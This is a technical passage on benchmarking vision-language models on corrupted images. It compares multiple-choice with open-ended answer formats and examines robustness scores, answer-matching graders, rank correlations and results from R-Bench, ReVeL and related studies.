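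Take the blurred bus again, with the options 43, 48, 45 and 13 and the key 43. On the clean image, an invented model gives them 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Its uncertainty is 0.79 and its calibration error 0.4. After the blur it gives 10%, 80%, 5% and 5%, so it is now confidently wrong. Its uncertainty is 0.51 and its calibration error 0.8, which makes $\Delta S = -0.27$ and $\Delta C = 0.4$:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.27 \approx -0.51$$

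Accuracy would record this only as a lost answer. The next table compares it with three other changes.

| Clean probabilities for 43, 48, 45, 13 | After the blur | Answer | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 10, 10% | 10, 80, 5, 5% | Right, then wrong | −0.51 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10% | 30, 40, 15, 15% | Right, then wrong | 0 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10% | 40, 30, 15, 15% | Right both times | −0.20 |
| 30, 40, 15, 15% | 40, 30, 15, 15% | Wrong, then right | −0.20 |

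In the first two rows, both models go from a right answer to a wrong one, but the score also reflects the uncertainty in the second model's output. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person could catch that mistake. The third row shows a weakening that doesn't change accuracy. Such changes are common in BENCH-C. On images with the heaviest snow, mPLUG-Owl3's RAS ranged from −0.128 to +0.071 among questions whose answers hadn't changed.

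The last two rows show less desirable results. A model that keeps the right answer scores lower than one that switches to a wrong answer with low confidence, and a switch from a wrong answer to the right one counts as a deterioration when the two options are nearly tied. This happens because a right answer given with 40% confidence is further from 1 (0.6) than a wrong answer with the same confidence is from 0 (0.4).

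The RAS includes two penalties that can only lower it, which weakens Sui and colleagues' argument that the models got worse even in the 28 cases where accuracy rose. They base this on the average RAS, which was negative in all 28. But if the probabilities only fluctuate, with as many improvements as losses, the average RAS will still be negative. In eight of the cases, the average calibration error fell, and the penalties alone made the RAS negative. For example, Idefics3-Llama3 under mild spatter answered six more questions correctly and lowered its calibration error by 0.010, yet its RAS was −0.001. McNemar's test gives a better reason to distrust these gains.

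RAS adds little to the accuracy drop as a way of ranking models. In the first version, the two rankings of the 13 models have a correlation of 0.96, although Sui and colleagues describe them as not very consistent. The main difference is that Falcon2-VLM has the smallest accuracy drop but only the third-best RAS, while mPLUG-Owl3 moves from third to first. The first version gave more weight to questions with more inconsistent answers, and the current one uses plain averages. This changes the scores somewhat. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's went from −0.129 to −0.118.

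RAS also depends entirely on the letter probabilities. These also reflect the model's preferences for certain positions and labels, and they may mean little if the model would have answered with a sentence instead of a letter. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the current version estimates them by sampling answers repeatedly. With ten samples per question, each estimate could change only in steps of 10 percentage points. That is far too coarse to detect the shifts of a few hundredths that separate most models in BENCH-C, unless the estimates are averaged over many questions.

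## How far apart are the two formats on undamaged images?

On clean images, models usually score about 10 to 25 points lower when they have to write an answer than when they can pick one from a list. A corruption study that uses both formats therefore starts with a gap that corruption didn't cause. The size of this gap doesn't show whether the two formats rank models in the same order, since every model could lose 20 points without changing the ranking.

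### Turning options back into an open question

The simplest way to make a multiple-choice question open-ended is to delete its options. This works for "How many apples are in the basket?" but not for "Ammonia is", which has several true endings. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who made MMBench) built a filter for questions that can stand alone. A language model first removes questions that refer to their options, are unfinished sentences or ask for an opinion. It then removes those with several substantially different right answers. Only 44.1% of 900 MMMU questions and 48.9% of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam set, passed. In an annotated sample, the filter's error rates were 2% to 4%.

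To avoid losing half of a benchmark, Liu, Li and colleagues developed ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), which rewrites each question according to its type:

- **Number:** The new question specifies the unit and the answer format, and a program compares the numbers.
- **Keyword:** A language model lists acceptable variants, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke", and a program looks for them in the reply.
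- **Free answer:** "Goya created this work while", which the options complete, becomes "Goya created this work while holding what professional position?" A language model grades the reply.
- **True or false:** If the question depends on its options, each option becomes a statement, and the model has to judge all of them correctly.

| Benchmark | Number | Keyword | Free answer | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
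| EMMA (physics and chemistry with images) | 39.0% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 17.0% | 18.2% |
| MME-RealWorld (detailed real-world images) | 3.3% | 55.7% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 19.9% |

The true-or-false questions aren't open-ended, because the model still sees every option. They are also harder to pass, because a single mistake fails the whole question, as in circular evaluation. Models also mark too many statements as true. According to the supplement to *Beyond Multiple Choice*, 63% to 86% of their wrong replies to such questions from MMMU-Pro marked more than one statement as true. Some of the loss on EMMA therefore comes from a stricter scoring rule, so MMMU and MME-RealWorld are better guides to the effect of removing options.

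### How much accuracy do models lose?

Liu, Li and colleagues tested 14 models without further training, and all of them scored lower on the rewritten questions. Scores fell by 12 to 28 points on MMMU and by 9 to 18 points on MME-RealWorld.

Lucky guesses account for part of the gap between the two formats. If a model's open score is the share of answers it knows, the earlier formula for guessing predicts a multiple-choice score of $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{open}} + (1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{open}})/K$.

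Liu, Li and colleagues used this formula in a separate experiment. They added five wrong options to each question in SimpleQA and VisualSimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions, and the models' scores rose more than the formula predicts. They concluded that the options give models a large signal beyond the benefit of random guessing.

The next table applies the formula to their rewritten benchmarks, assuming four options per question on MMMU and five on MME-RealWorld.

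| Model | MMMU, open | Open plus guessing | MMMU, multiple choice | MME-RealWorld, open | Open plus guessing | MME-RealWorld, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.5% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 42.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% | 46.5% | 57.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.9% | 60.9% | 68.2% | 37.4% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.5% | 59.9% | 68.5% | 41.5% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
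| InternVL3-8B | 32.1% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 33.2% | 46.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9% | 48.9% | 51.9% | 32.8% | 46.2% | 44.8% |

On MMMU, all six models do better with options than guessing would explain, some by about 10 points. On MME-RealWorld, the score predicted from guessing is within 4 points of the actual score for every model, and three models score below the prediction. Guessing alone could therefore explain most of the gap on questions about real-world images, which are closer to what corruption tests use. This is a rough check, because a model that misreads an image will often choose a wrong option that fits its misreading instead of guessing at random.

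The grader also contributes to the gap. Liu, Li and colleagues checked 600 graded replies and found that ReVeL's mixture of rules and model grading was right on 98.5% of them. On MMMU, however, it accepted only 93.2% of the correct replies. The published rates fit a sample of 150 replies in which it rejected 5 of 74 correct ones. Wrong rejections like these often occur when fixed rules grade an answer that can be written in many ways. Correcting GPT-4.1 mini's open score for these error rates would raise it from 51.6% to about 55% and reduce the model's gap from 13.7 to about 11 points.

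The size of the gap also depends on how the questions are converted. In an experiment that deleted the options and kept only suitable MMMU questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.6% with options and 21.4% without, a gap of 30 points. With ReVeL's rewritten questions, the same model's gap on MMMU is 20 points. Any report of such a gap should therefore include how the open questions were made.

### What happens when the options change?

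Liu, Li and colleagues also kept the multiple-choice format but replaced the correct option with "None of the above". In one case, GPT-4.1 had to name the medium of a painting by Margaret Gere. When the options included the correct answer, egg tempera, it described a matte, almost chalky surface and chose correctly. Without that option, it described the same painting as having a rich, layered texture typical of oil paint, and chose oil. The options had apparently influenced its description.

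The statistics from this experiment are harder to interpret because they cover only MMMU questions that a model answered correctly with the original options and wrongly after the change. For four models, the reasoning contradicted the chosen option in 12% to 22% of the original replies and in 47% to 64% of the new ones. Selecting questions this way would be expected to produce some increase.

On MMMU, models also chose the previously correct letter 31% to 43% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised answer positions. But a model choosing at random among three remaining distractors would pick the old letter up to a third of the time, so most of these rates are weak evidence of memorisation.

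### Training on multiple choice widens the gap

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model by rewarding it for correct final answers. On a multiple-choice question, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-reasoned answer. To see how this affects open answers, Liu, Li and colleagues trained two models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMMU in both formats.

| Model | Multiple choice, before and after | Open, before and after | Gap, before and after |
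|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.6% and 50.9% | 11.8% and 11.6% | 34.8 and 39.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% and 56.4% | 21.4% and 17.1% | 30.2 and 39.3 points |

After training, the 7B model scores almost 5 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 4 points lower on open-ended ones, so whether it ranks above or below the original depends on the format.

Training instead on ReVeL's rewritten questions raised the 7B model's average open score on the four benchmarks from 28.5% to 34.0%, and its multiple-choice score from 43.7% to 46.8%. Part of the gain in open answers probably comes from practice with ReVeL's answer formats. The 3B model improved most on EMMA, where half of the questions are true-or-false lists, rising from 5.7% to 18.6%. It gained 4 to 5 points on the other three.

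### Do the formats rank models alike?

Two studies that compared the rankings directly reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues used AutoConverter to turn open questions into multiple-choice ones by adding distractors. They compared the models' ranking by multiple-choice accuracy with their ranking by GPT-4o's grades of the open replies. The correlation was 0.85 on VQAv2, 0.71 on OKVQA (questions that require outside knowledge) and 0.97 on VizWiz. The string rules that had failed on VQAv2 also did poorly on the other two datasets, where the rankings they produced had correlations with GPT-4o's of only 0.19 (OKVQA) and 0.00 (VizWiz). Zhang and colleagues concluded that converted questions preserve the differences between models.

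Rosenthal and colleagues instead removed the options from A-OKVQA, V\*Bench and HRBench-4K, whose questions are about very large images. V\*Bench already had open reference answers. For the other two sets, the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct turned each correct option into a sentence, and the researchers checked these sentences by hand. The same model then graded the replies of seven open-weight models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between these grades and multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over 48 option formats, was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. The researchers concluded that multiple-choice accuracy is not a reliable proxy for general ability.

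These figures look further apart than they are because the two studies seem to use different coefficients. Rosenthal and colleagues report Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of models. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Zhang and colleagues name Spearman's $\rho$ for a neighbouring comparison, and probably used it here as well. It depends on how many places $d_i$ each of the $n$ models moves:

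$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the same two rankings, $\rho$ is usually further from zero than $\tau$. Rosenthal and colleagues published the accuracies needed to calculate $\rho$ for their models, and the scores from Liu, Li and colleagues allow the same calculation for their 14 models.

| Question set | How the second format was made | Models | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
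| VizWiz | Options added | 12 | 0.97 |
| EMMA | Rewritten by type | 14 | 0.94 |
| MMMU | Rewritten by type | 14 | 0.91 |
| MME-RealWorld | Rewritten by type | 14 | 0.88 |
| V\*Bench | Options removed | 7 | 0.86 |
| VQAv2 | Options added | 12 | 0.85 |
| OKVQA | Options added | 12 | 0.71 |
| HRBench-4K | Options removed | 7 | 0.71 |
| A-OKVQA | Options removed | 7 | 0.04 |

(The model count of 12 assumes that the supplement uses the same models as the main paper's test of string rules.)

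On the same scale, V\*Bench and HRBench-4K agree about as well as VQAv2 and OKVQA. Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from A-OKVQA.

### Why is A-OKVQA so different?

The averaging over 48 formats isn't the main reason. If one uses only the formats with capital letters, $\tau$ on A-OKVQA rises from 0.05 to 0.14, which is still very low. (The 0.05 comes from the published averages and differs slightly from the reported 0.09.)

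The range of models doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, though it could matter more, since it is easier to rank a 3B model and GPT-5 consistently than seven small models. Among the six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Liu, Li and colleagues tested, $\rho$ falls to 0.71 on MMMU but is about 0.93 on both EMMA and MME-RealWorld.

The type of question is a better explanation. A-OKVQA asks for general knowledge about a photograph, and such questions often have several acceptable answers. The model can use the options to identify the one the question writer had in mind. Without them, a sensible answer may differ from the single reference answer. Rosenthal and colleagues checked that each reference matched the correct option, but they don't describe filtering out questions that need the options. Zhang and colleagues had less of this problem because people wrote their questions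 to be answered without options.

The open scores fit this explanation. On A-OKVQA, models lose 29 to 57 points without options. On V\*Bench, which asks about visible details such as an object's colour, the largest loss is 12 points. Five of the seven models score between 30% and 35% on A-OKVQA in open form, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so their order is largely due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL has the best multiple-choice score (86.8%) and the worst open score (30.3%). Removing this model raises $\rho$ from 0.04 to 0.66.

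Another experiment by Rosenthal and colleagues suggests that many of the Qwen2.5-VL open answers marked wrong were acceptable. They showed each model its own open answer and then asked the multiple-choice question. On V\*Bench, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with capital letters from 79.9% to 73.9%, so the earlier answer evidently influenced its choice. On A-OKVQA, accuracy stayed at about 87.7%. If 70% of its open answers there had been wrong, seeing them would probably have lowered its accuracy too. The grader may have rejected good answers that differed from the reference. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically validate the grader.

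With only seven models, even the higher correlations are uncertain. Two unrelated rankings would produce a $\tau$ of 0.52 or more about 7% of the time. The safest reading is that the two formats usually rank models similarly when the question has one clear answer, but can't determine the order of models with similar scores.

### Matching free answers to a reference

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should stop offering answer options. In answer matching, a model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then decides whether this answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question itself.

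Their first test used text-only mathematics problems for which a program can reliably check free answers. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with that program, using Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and a value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. All methods scored the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

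| Scoring method | Agreement, $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Under multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The true-or-false method gave the model about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often for different questions, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two methods agree.

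Chandak and colleagues then had people grade free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Grades from recent language models matched the human grades almost as well as the human grades matched each other. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of several models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to consider. This saving wouldn't apply to corruption tests that ask for a single letter.

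To use this method, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions because those questions were too vague without options or had several right answers. They tested the method only on text, and did not check whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

Matchers can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a language model's grades agreed with human ones on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The model rejected another 10.8% that people considered correct and accepted 0.9% that they considered wrong, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% by the model's grades and 72.0% by human ones. Some rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A better matcher can't fully solve this if the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a grader that relies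 only on references is limited by what they leave out.

### Each format needs its own clean score

A corruption study should measure each accuracy drop from the clean score in the same format. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 51.7% on MME-RealWorld in multiple-choice form and 41.5% in open form. If blur lowered its open-form score to 36%, the drop would be 5.5 points. Subtracting 36% from the multiple-choice score would give 15.7 points, of which 10.2 come from the change of format.

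The two formats' scores on clean images should come from the same questions. If a filter removes questions that can't be answered without their options, the tester has to recalculate the multiple-choice score without those questions. The conversion method, prompt and grader should stay the same for clean and corrupted images.

As with string rules, even a constant grader changes the size of a drop. If it accepts a share $r$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

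$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (r-f)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With the legal grader's error rates, $r$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 0.03, so a true drop of 20 points would appear as about 16. The problem is larger if blur makes correct answers less specific and the grader rejects more of them, because the score then falls even if the model answers just as many questions correctly. To detect this, people would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions on both clean and corrupted images.

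## Do the two formats agree on corrupted images?

The two formats could agree on the size of the accuracy drop a corruption causes, or they could agree on the order of models by robustness even if the drops differ. The drops are unlikely to be the same size, because guessing and several other features of the formats change them.

### What should one expect?

Suppose a model answers 60% of open-ended questions correctly on clean images and 20% on corrupted ones, and the grader makes no mistakes. If the model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its scores become 70% and 40%. Lucky guesses hide a quarter of the drop, which shrinks from 40 points to 30. With $K$ options, the general rule is

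$$\Delta_{\text{MC}} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,\Delta_{\text{open}}$$

A two-option test would therefore show half of the open-ended drop, and a ten-option test nine tenths of it.

Other effects can make the drop smaller or larger, as the table shows for the same model.

| Format and assumption | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Four options, random guessing | 70% | 40% | 30 |
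| The same, but corrupted images still rule out two options in half of the questions the model can't answer | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Random guessing, with unparsed replies rising from 2% to 12% and counted as wrong | 68.6% | 35.2% | 33.4 |
| Random guessing under circular evaluation | 60.2% | 20.3% | 39.8 |

In the third row, the options help the model use what it can partly see, which reduces the drop further. In the last two rows, the drop moves back towards the open-ended one. A circular drop can even exceed 40 points if the corruption also makes some answers depend on the order of the options.

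An imperfect grader shrinks the open-ended drop instead, by the factor $r-f$ from the previous section (the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones). The expected ratio of the two drops is then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{MC}}}{\Delta_{\text{open}}} = \frac{1-1/K}{r-f}$$

With four options, the two drops are equal when $r-f$ is 0.75, and the multiple-choice drop is the larger one when $r-f$ is below that. A grader that gives partial credit can also make the multiple-choice drop the larger one, because a model that can't make out the bus and writes "a vehicle" may still get 0.4 points.

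The difference between the two drops always equals the change in the gap between the formats. If $G$ is the multiple-choice score minus the open-ended score, then

$$\Delta_{\text{MC}} - \Delta_{\text{open}} = G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In the example, random guessing widens the gap between the formats from 10 to 20 points under corruption, so multiple-choice accuracy drops less. But a model can also use the options to infer which of several sensible answers the question writer wanted. This may help most on clean images, where the model can make out enough to use the hint. The gap would then narrow under corruption, so multiple-choice accuracy would drop more. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

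### R-Bench and its three tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, tested models on corrupted photographs using multiple-choice questions, questions with short free answers, and captioning. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied position bias.) The benchmark covers 33 types of corruption. Some are digital, while others required retaking the photograph in worse conditions, for example with an obstacle in front of the lens.

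Li and colleagues defined three strengths of corruption by their effect on viewers. At low strength, viewers can see a difference from the original. At middle strength, the content looks noticeably different but viewers still understand it. At high strength, the damage can mislead viewers, for instance about how many people are in the picture.

Tang, Chen and colleagues report R-Bench results for newer models in two papers, *Robust-R1* (2026) and *Robust-U1* (2026). In *Robust-R1*, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe the damage to an image before answering. In *Robust-U1*, they trained BAGEL to produce a repaired version of the image first. The table shows how far each score fell from low to high corruption strength; a negative number means the score rose.

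| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.8 | −0.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 7.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| InternVL-4B | 3.2 | −1.3 | 8.2 |
| BAGEL | 13.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| TeCoA | 6.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Robust CLIP | 6.8 | −2.4 | 3.1 |
| Robust LLaVA | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust-R1 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 5.8 |
| Robust-U1 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

For all nine models, multiple-choice scores fell more than free-answer scores, with average drops of 6.4 and 0.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, fell from 64.1% to 57.3% on multiple choice but rose from 48.7% to 49.0% on free answers. Guessing would be expected to make multiple-choice scores fall less than free-answer scores. Multiple-choice scores also fell more for seven of the first eight models in Li and colleagues' results, which cover 20 models from 2024 and earlier; the exception is Gemini Flash.

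### Can these numbers be compared?

The multiple-choice and free-answer tasks each have their own set of 495 question-answer pairs, so the questions in one may be about details that the damage hides, while those in the other are about things that stay visible. This would be a problem even if the tasks shared some photographs.

The questions also seem to differ between strengths. Nearly all the published multiple-choice percentages fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 170 questions at low strength, 161 at middle strength and 164 at high strength. These add up to 495, so each question probably appears at only one strength. A fall from low to high could therefore mean that the second set of questions was harder. (The scores of GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and MiniCPM fit these totals only if two columns are swapped, so some of Li and colleagues' figures may be under the wrong strength.)

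All the models answered the same sets of questions, so similar drops in nine models' scores are not nine independent pieces of evidence. If the high-strength multiple-choice set happens to be hard, every model will score lower on it. The sets are also small, which makes the estimates imprecise. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's multiple-choice score fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of more than 10 points.

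Some evidence suggests that harder questions don't explain the whole fall. Tang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three other multiple-choice sets that used the same questions at every intensity. From 25% to 100% intensity, it lost 4.2 to 4.7 points on those sets, not far from the 6.8 it lost on R-Bench. BAGEL, however, lost 2.6 to 5.1 points on those sets and 13.8 on R-Bench.

Comparing low with high strength also leaves out the step from clean to low, which may be the bigger one. In *Robust-U1*, the trained model scored 78.2% on clean R-Bench images with its repair step switched off and 56.1% on corrupted ones. These scores combine all three tasks, so we can't tell from the 22-point drop how the formats differ. Li and colleagues collected a clean original for every damaged image, although *CLEAR* describes R-Bench as having no clean references and only one severity. Scoring the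 originals separately by task and strength would remove most of the problem with unequal questions.

Another limit is that a score near zero has little room to fall. Robust LLaVA's captions scored 0.7% at all three strengths, so the lack of a drop is not evidence of robustness.

### What partial credit does

In R-Bench, a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. If the model doesn't give a letter, GPT decides whether its reply matches the correct option. Free answers and captions get a score from 0 to 1 for completeness, precision and relevance. Li and colleagues had the judge score each sample five times and took a weighted average.

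Partial credit can make a loss of detail look small. If the reference is "a red double-decker bus", a model might write that for the clean image but only "a bus" for the damaged one, and a judge might lower its score from 1 to 0.6. On a multiple-choice question with the options "bus", "tram", "truck" and "van", the model would lose nothing, but if the distractors were other kinds of bus, it might lose the whole point. Which format shows the larger drop again depends on the distractors.

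Partial credit also changes the meaning of R-Bench's measure of relative robustness, which multiplies two scores:

$$R_r = \mathrm{Score}(\text{reference answer}, \text{clean reply}) \times \mathrm{Score}(\text{clean reply}, \text{damaged reply})$$

For multiple choice, this measure is the share of questions that the model gets right both times. With free answers, it can also fall because the model words an equally good answer differently. If both replies deserve full credit but the judge scores their similarity at 0.8, the measure shows a loss of 20%.

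The choice of judge also matters. Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and rescored Robust-U1's replies with two other models. The table shows how many points the scores fall from low to high corruption strength.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Free answers | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.5 | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

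Tang and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on the judge. That is reasonable for Robust-U1's overall score, which stays between 71.2% and 74.0%, but the measured fall in caption quality more than doubles from one judge to another. Even the multiple-choice fall changes by up to 3.7 points, presumably because some replies don't give a clear letter and the judges score them differently. With all three judges, the fall is smaller for free answers than for multiple choice.

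### Do the formats rank models alike?

Comparing models with each other avoids some of these problems, since they all answered the same questions. Among the nine models in the first R-Bench table, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and free-answer scores is 0.93 at low corruption strength and 0.88 at high strength, about as high as the better correlations on clean images. The two formats therefore largely agree on which models do best on corrupted images.

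The two formats agree less about robustness. If the models are ranked by how much accuracy they lose between low and high strength, the correlation between the formats is only 0.40. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would reach that value about one time in seven. Robust CLIP has the third-largest drop on multiple choice but the largest gain on free answers. Much of this disagreement could be noise. Most of the multiple-choice drops lie within 5 points of each other and each has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test may be too small to rank models by accuracy drop even if it is large enough to rank them by accuracy.

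In *Robust-R1*, Tang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on damaged images without the reasoning steps. At high corruption strength, this version scored 47.6% on multiple choice, compared with 57.3% for the original model, a net loss of 16 questions out of 164. On free answers, it scored 48.6% and the original scored 49.0%. Multiple choice alone would therefore suggest that the training had made the model much less robust, even though the free-answer score barely changed. Both versions answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the loss. The training may have affected how the model responds to a list of options rather than how well it sees.

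### Results in the expected direction

Some R-Bench results also fit the guessing prediction. In *Robust-U1*, Tang and colleagues used four image-restoration programs to clean up the corrupted images before Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered.

| Type of restoration | Fall on multiple choice | Fall on free answers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Deblurring | 6.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Denoising | 4.9 points | 9.1 points |
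| Dehazing | 10.9 points | 11.0 points |

With the same question sets, scores for free answers now fall at least as much as scores for multiple choice. Restored pictures differ from damaged ones, and the restoration program may distort a badly damaged picture further. Still, the questions alone evidently don't determine the usual pattern on R-Bench.

*CLEAR* also found a larger drop for open-ended answers, this time measured from clean images. Of its six test sets, only MM-Vet, which has 218 questions, is open-ended. At the highest severity, its trained model lost 9.2 points on MM-Vet and an average of about 4.5 points on the other five sets, calculated from the published average over all six.

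Differences in the tests' questions could also explain this. *CLEAR* attributes the large drop on MM-Vet to questions that require several visual details at once. On RealWorldQA, one of the closed tests, the model lost only 0.4 points, apparently because the questions depend more on the layout of a scene than on fine detail. The closed tests therefore differ greatly from one another, and comparing one open test with five closed ones can't separate the effect of format from that of content.

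### What happens when most of the image is gone?

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) damaged images much more severely. They tested seven open models on three closed tests, A-OKVQA, MME and POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. They also tried to move away from closed answers by having the models describe images freely in a fourth test, AMBER, which measures the share of the annotated content that a description mentions (coverage).

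They either painted part of the image black or mixed the whole image with random noise, a condition the paper calls "blur". Their "no image" condition was a completely black picture, because some of the models don't accept a question without an image. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Image | POPE accuracy | A-OKVQA accuracy | MME accuracy | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
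| Original | 95.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 50.2% |
| Half black | 86.7% | 74.7% | 78.0% | 43.2% |
| Three quarters black | 78.4% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 36.1% |
| 50% noise | 89.0% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| 75% noise | 66.9% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 45.8% |
| All black | 51.1% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 4.0% |

Lan and colleagues argue that accuracy falls surprisingly little, given how much of the picture is missing. The falls look larger when compared with the models' scores on all-black images. With three quarters of the image black, the models lose 39% of what the picture adds to their POPE score, and with 75% noise they lose 64%. Hiding three quarters of the pixels also need not remove three quarters of the answers, since the object may be in the part that is still visible.

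Accuracy in the yes/no format understates the loss from corruption. When most of an image is black, a model that answers "no" whenever it detects nothing still gets the questions about absent objects right. In the version of POPE described below, blacking out three quarters of the image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 97% to 77%, but the share of objects in the image that it found fell further, from 95% to 58%.

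With 75% noise, the coverage of free descriptions in AMBER fell by 4.4 points on average, while POPE accuracy fell by 28.7. The two figures aren't directly comparable because AMBER uses different images and scoring. Coverage may have fallen so little because a model describing a noisy picture can mention the large, obvious objects and leave out the rest, whereas each POPE question is about one particular object. Models can also be selective in R-Bench captions. So open-ended tasks aren't always harder under corruption, and captions are a poor substitute for free answers to the same questions.

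### Adding "unknown" to the options

Lan and colleagues also changed the POPE questions in two ways. The simpler change added "unknown" as a third option alongside "yes" and "no". The next table shows accuracy on original images and on images with 75% noise, with "unknown" counted as wrong.

| Model | Yes/no only | With "unknown" | Share of "unknown" under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% to 60% | 94% to 15% | 81% |
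| Gemma-3-12B | 94% to 54% | 89% to 13% | 78% |
| Molmo-7B | 95% to 75% | 94% to 69% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% to 65% | 96% to 62% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% to 71% | 98% to 72% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% to 71% | 97% to 70% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% to 72% | 94% to 74% | 0% |

When the only options are "yes" and "no", corrupting the images lowers Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 36 points and Qwen3-VL-4B's by 30, so the two models seem about equally robust. When "unknown" is added as an option, the drops are 79 and 34 points. But the larger model mostly chooses "unknown", and when it does answer "yes" or "no", it is right about 79% of the time.

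Lan and colleagues emphasise that most models rarely choose "unknown", which is true of five of the seven. The format therefore matters a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others. With the all-black image, almost every model answered "no" instead of "unknown". This is a sensible answer to a question about whether an object is in the picture, so it doesn't show that the models failed to detect the lack of information.

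### An open question that wasn't really tested open

The second change was to ask the model for a list of the most likely objects in the image. Lan and colleagues used only the model's predictions for the first token of its answer and didn't grade the list itself. They checked how highly the model ranked the first token of the target object's name among all possible tokens.

They used this measure on 117 images in which an editing program had replaced the object with something else, not on noisy or blacked-out images. The target's median rank was 85 in the original images and 458 after the replacement, and the average probability of its first token fell by 79%. On the yes/no version, the models still answered that the replaced object was present in 27% to 63% of cases.

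Lan and colleagues take the low rank in the original images as a sign that the models represent the object only weakly. The rank is poor evidence for this, because a list might begin with "The", a number, or a more prominent object and still name the target third. Using the most probable answer letter has the same problem when a model would have answered in a sentence. Grading the complete lists would give a much fairer comparison with the yes/no answers.

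### A paired design

None of these studies changes only the format. To do that, a tester has to ask the same question about the same image file in both formats, once with the clean image and once with the corrupted one:

1. Choose questions that have a single clear answer without their options. Many of the questions that Zhang and colleagues converted with AutoConverter already exist in both forms.
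2. Ask each version in a separate conversation, so that the model's open answer can't influence its choice of option.
3. Place the key equally often in each slot, and report unparsed replies separately.
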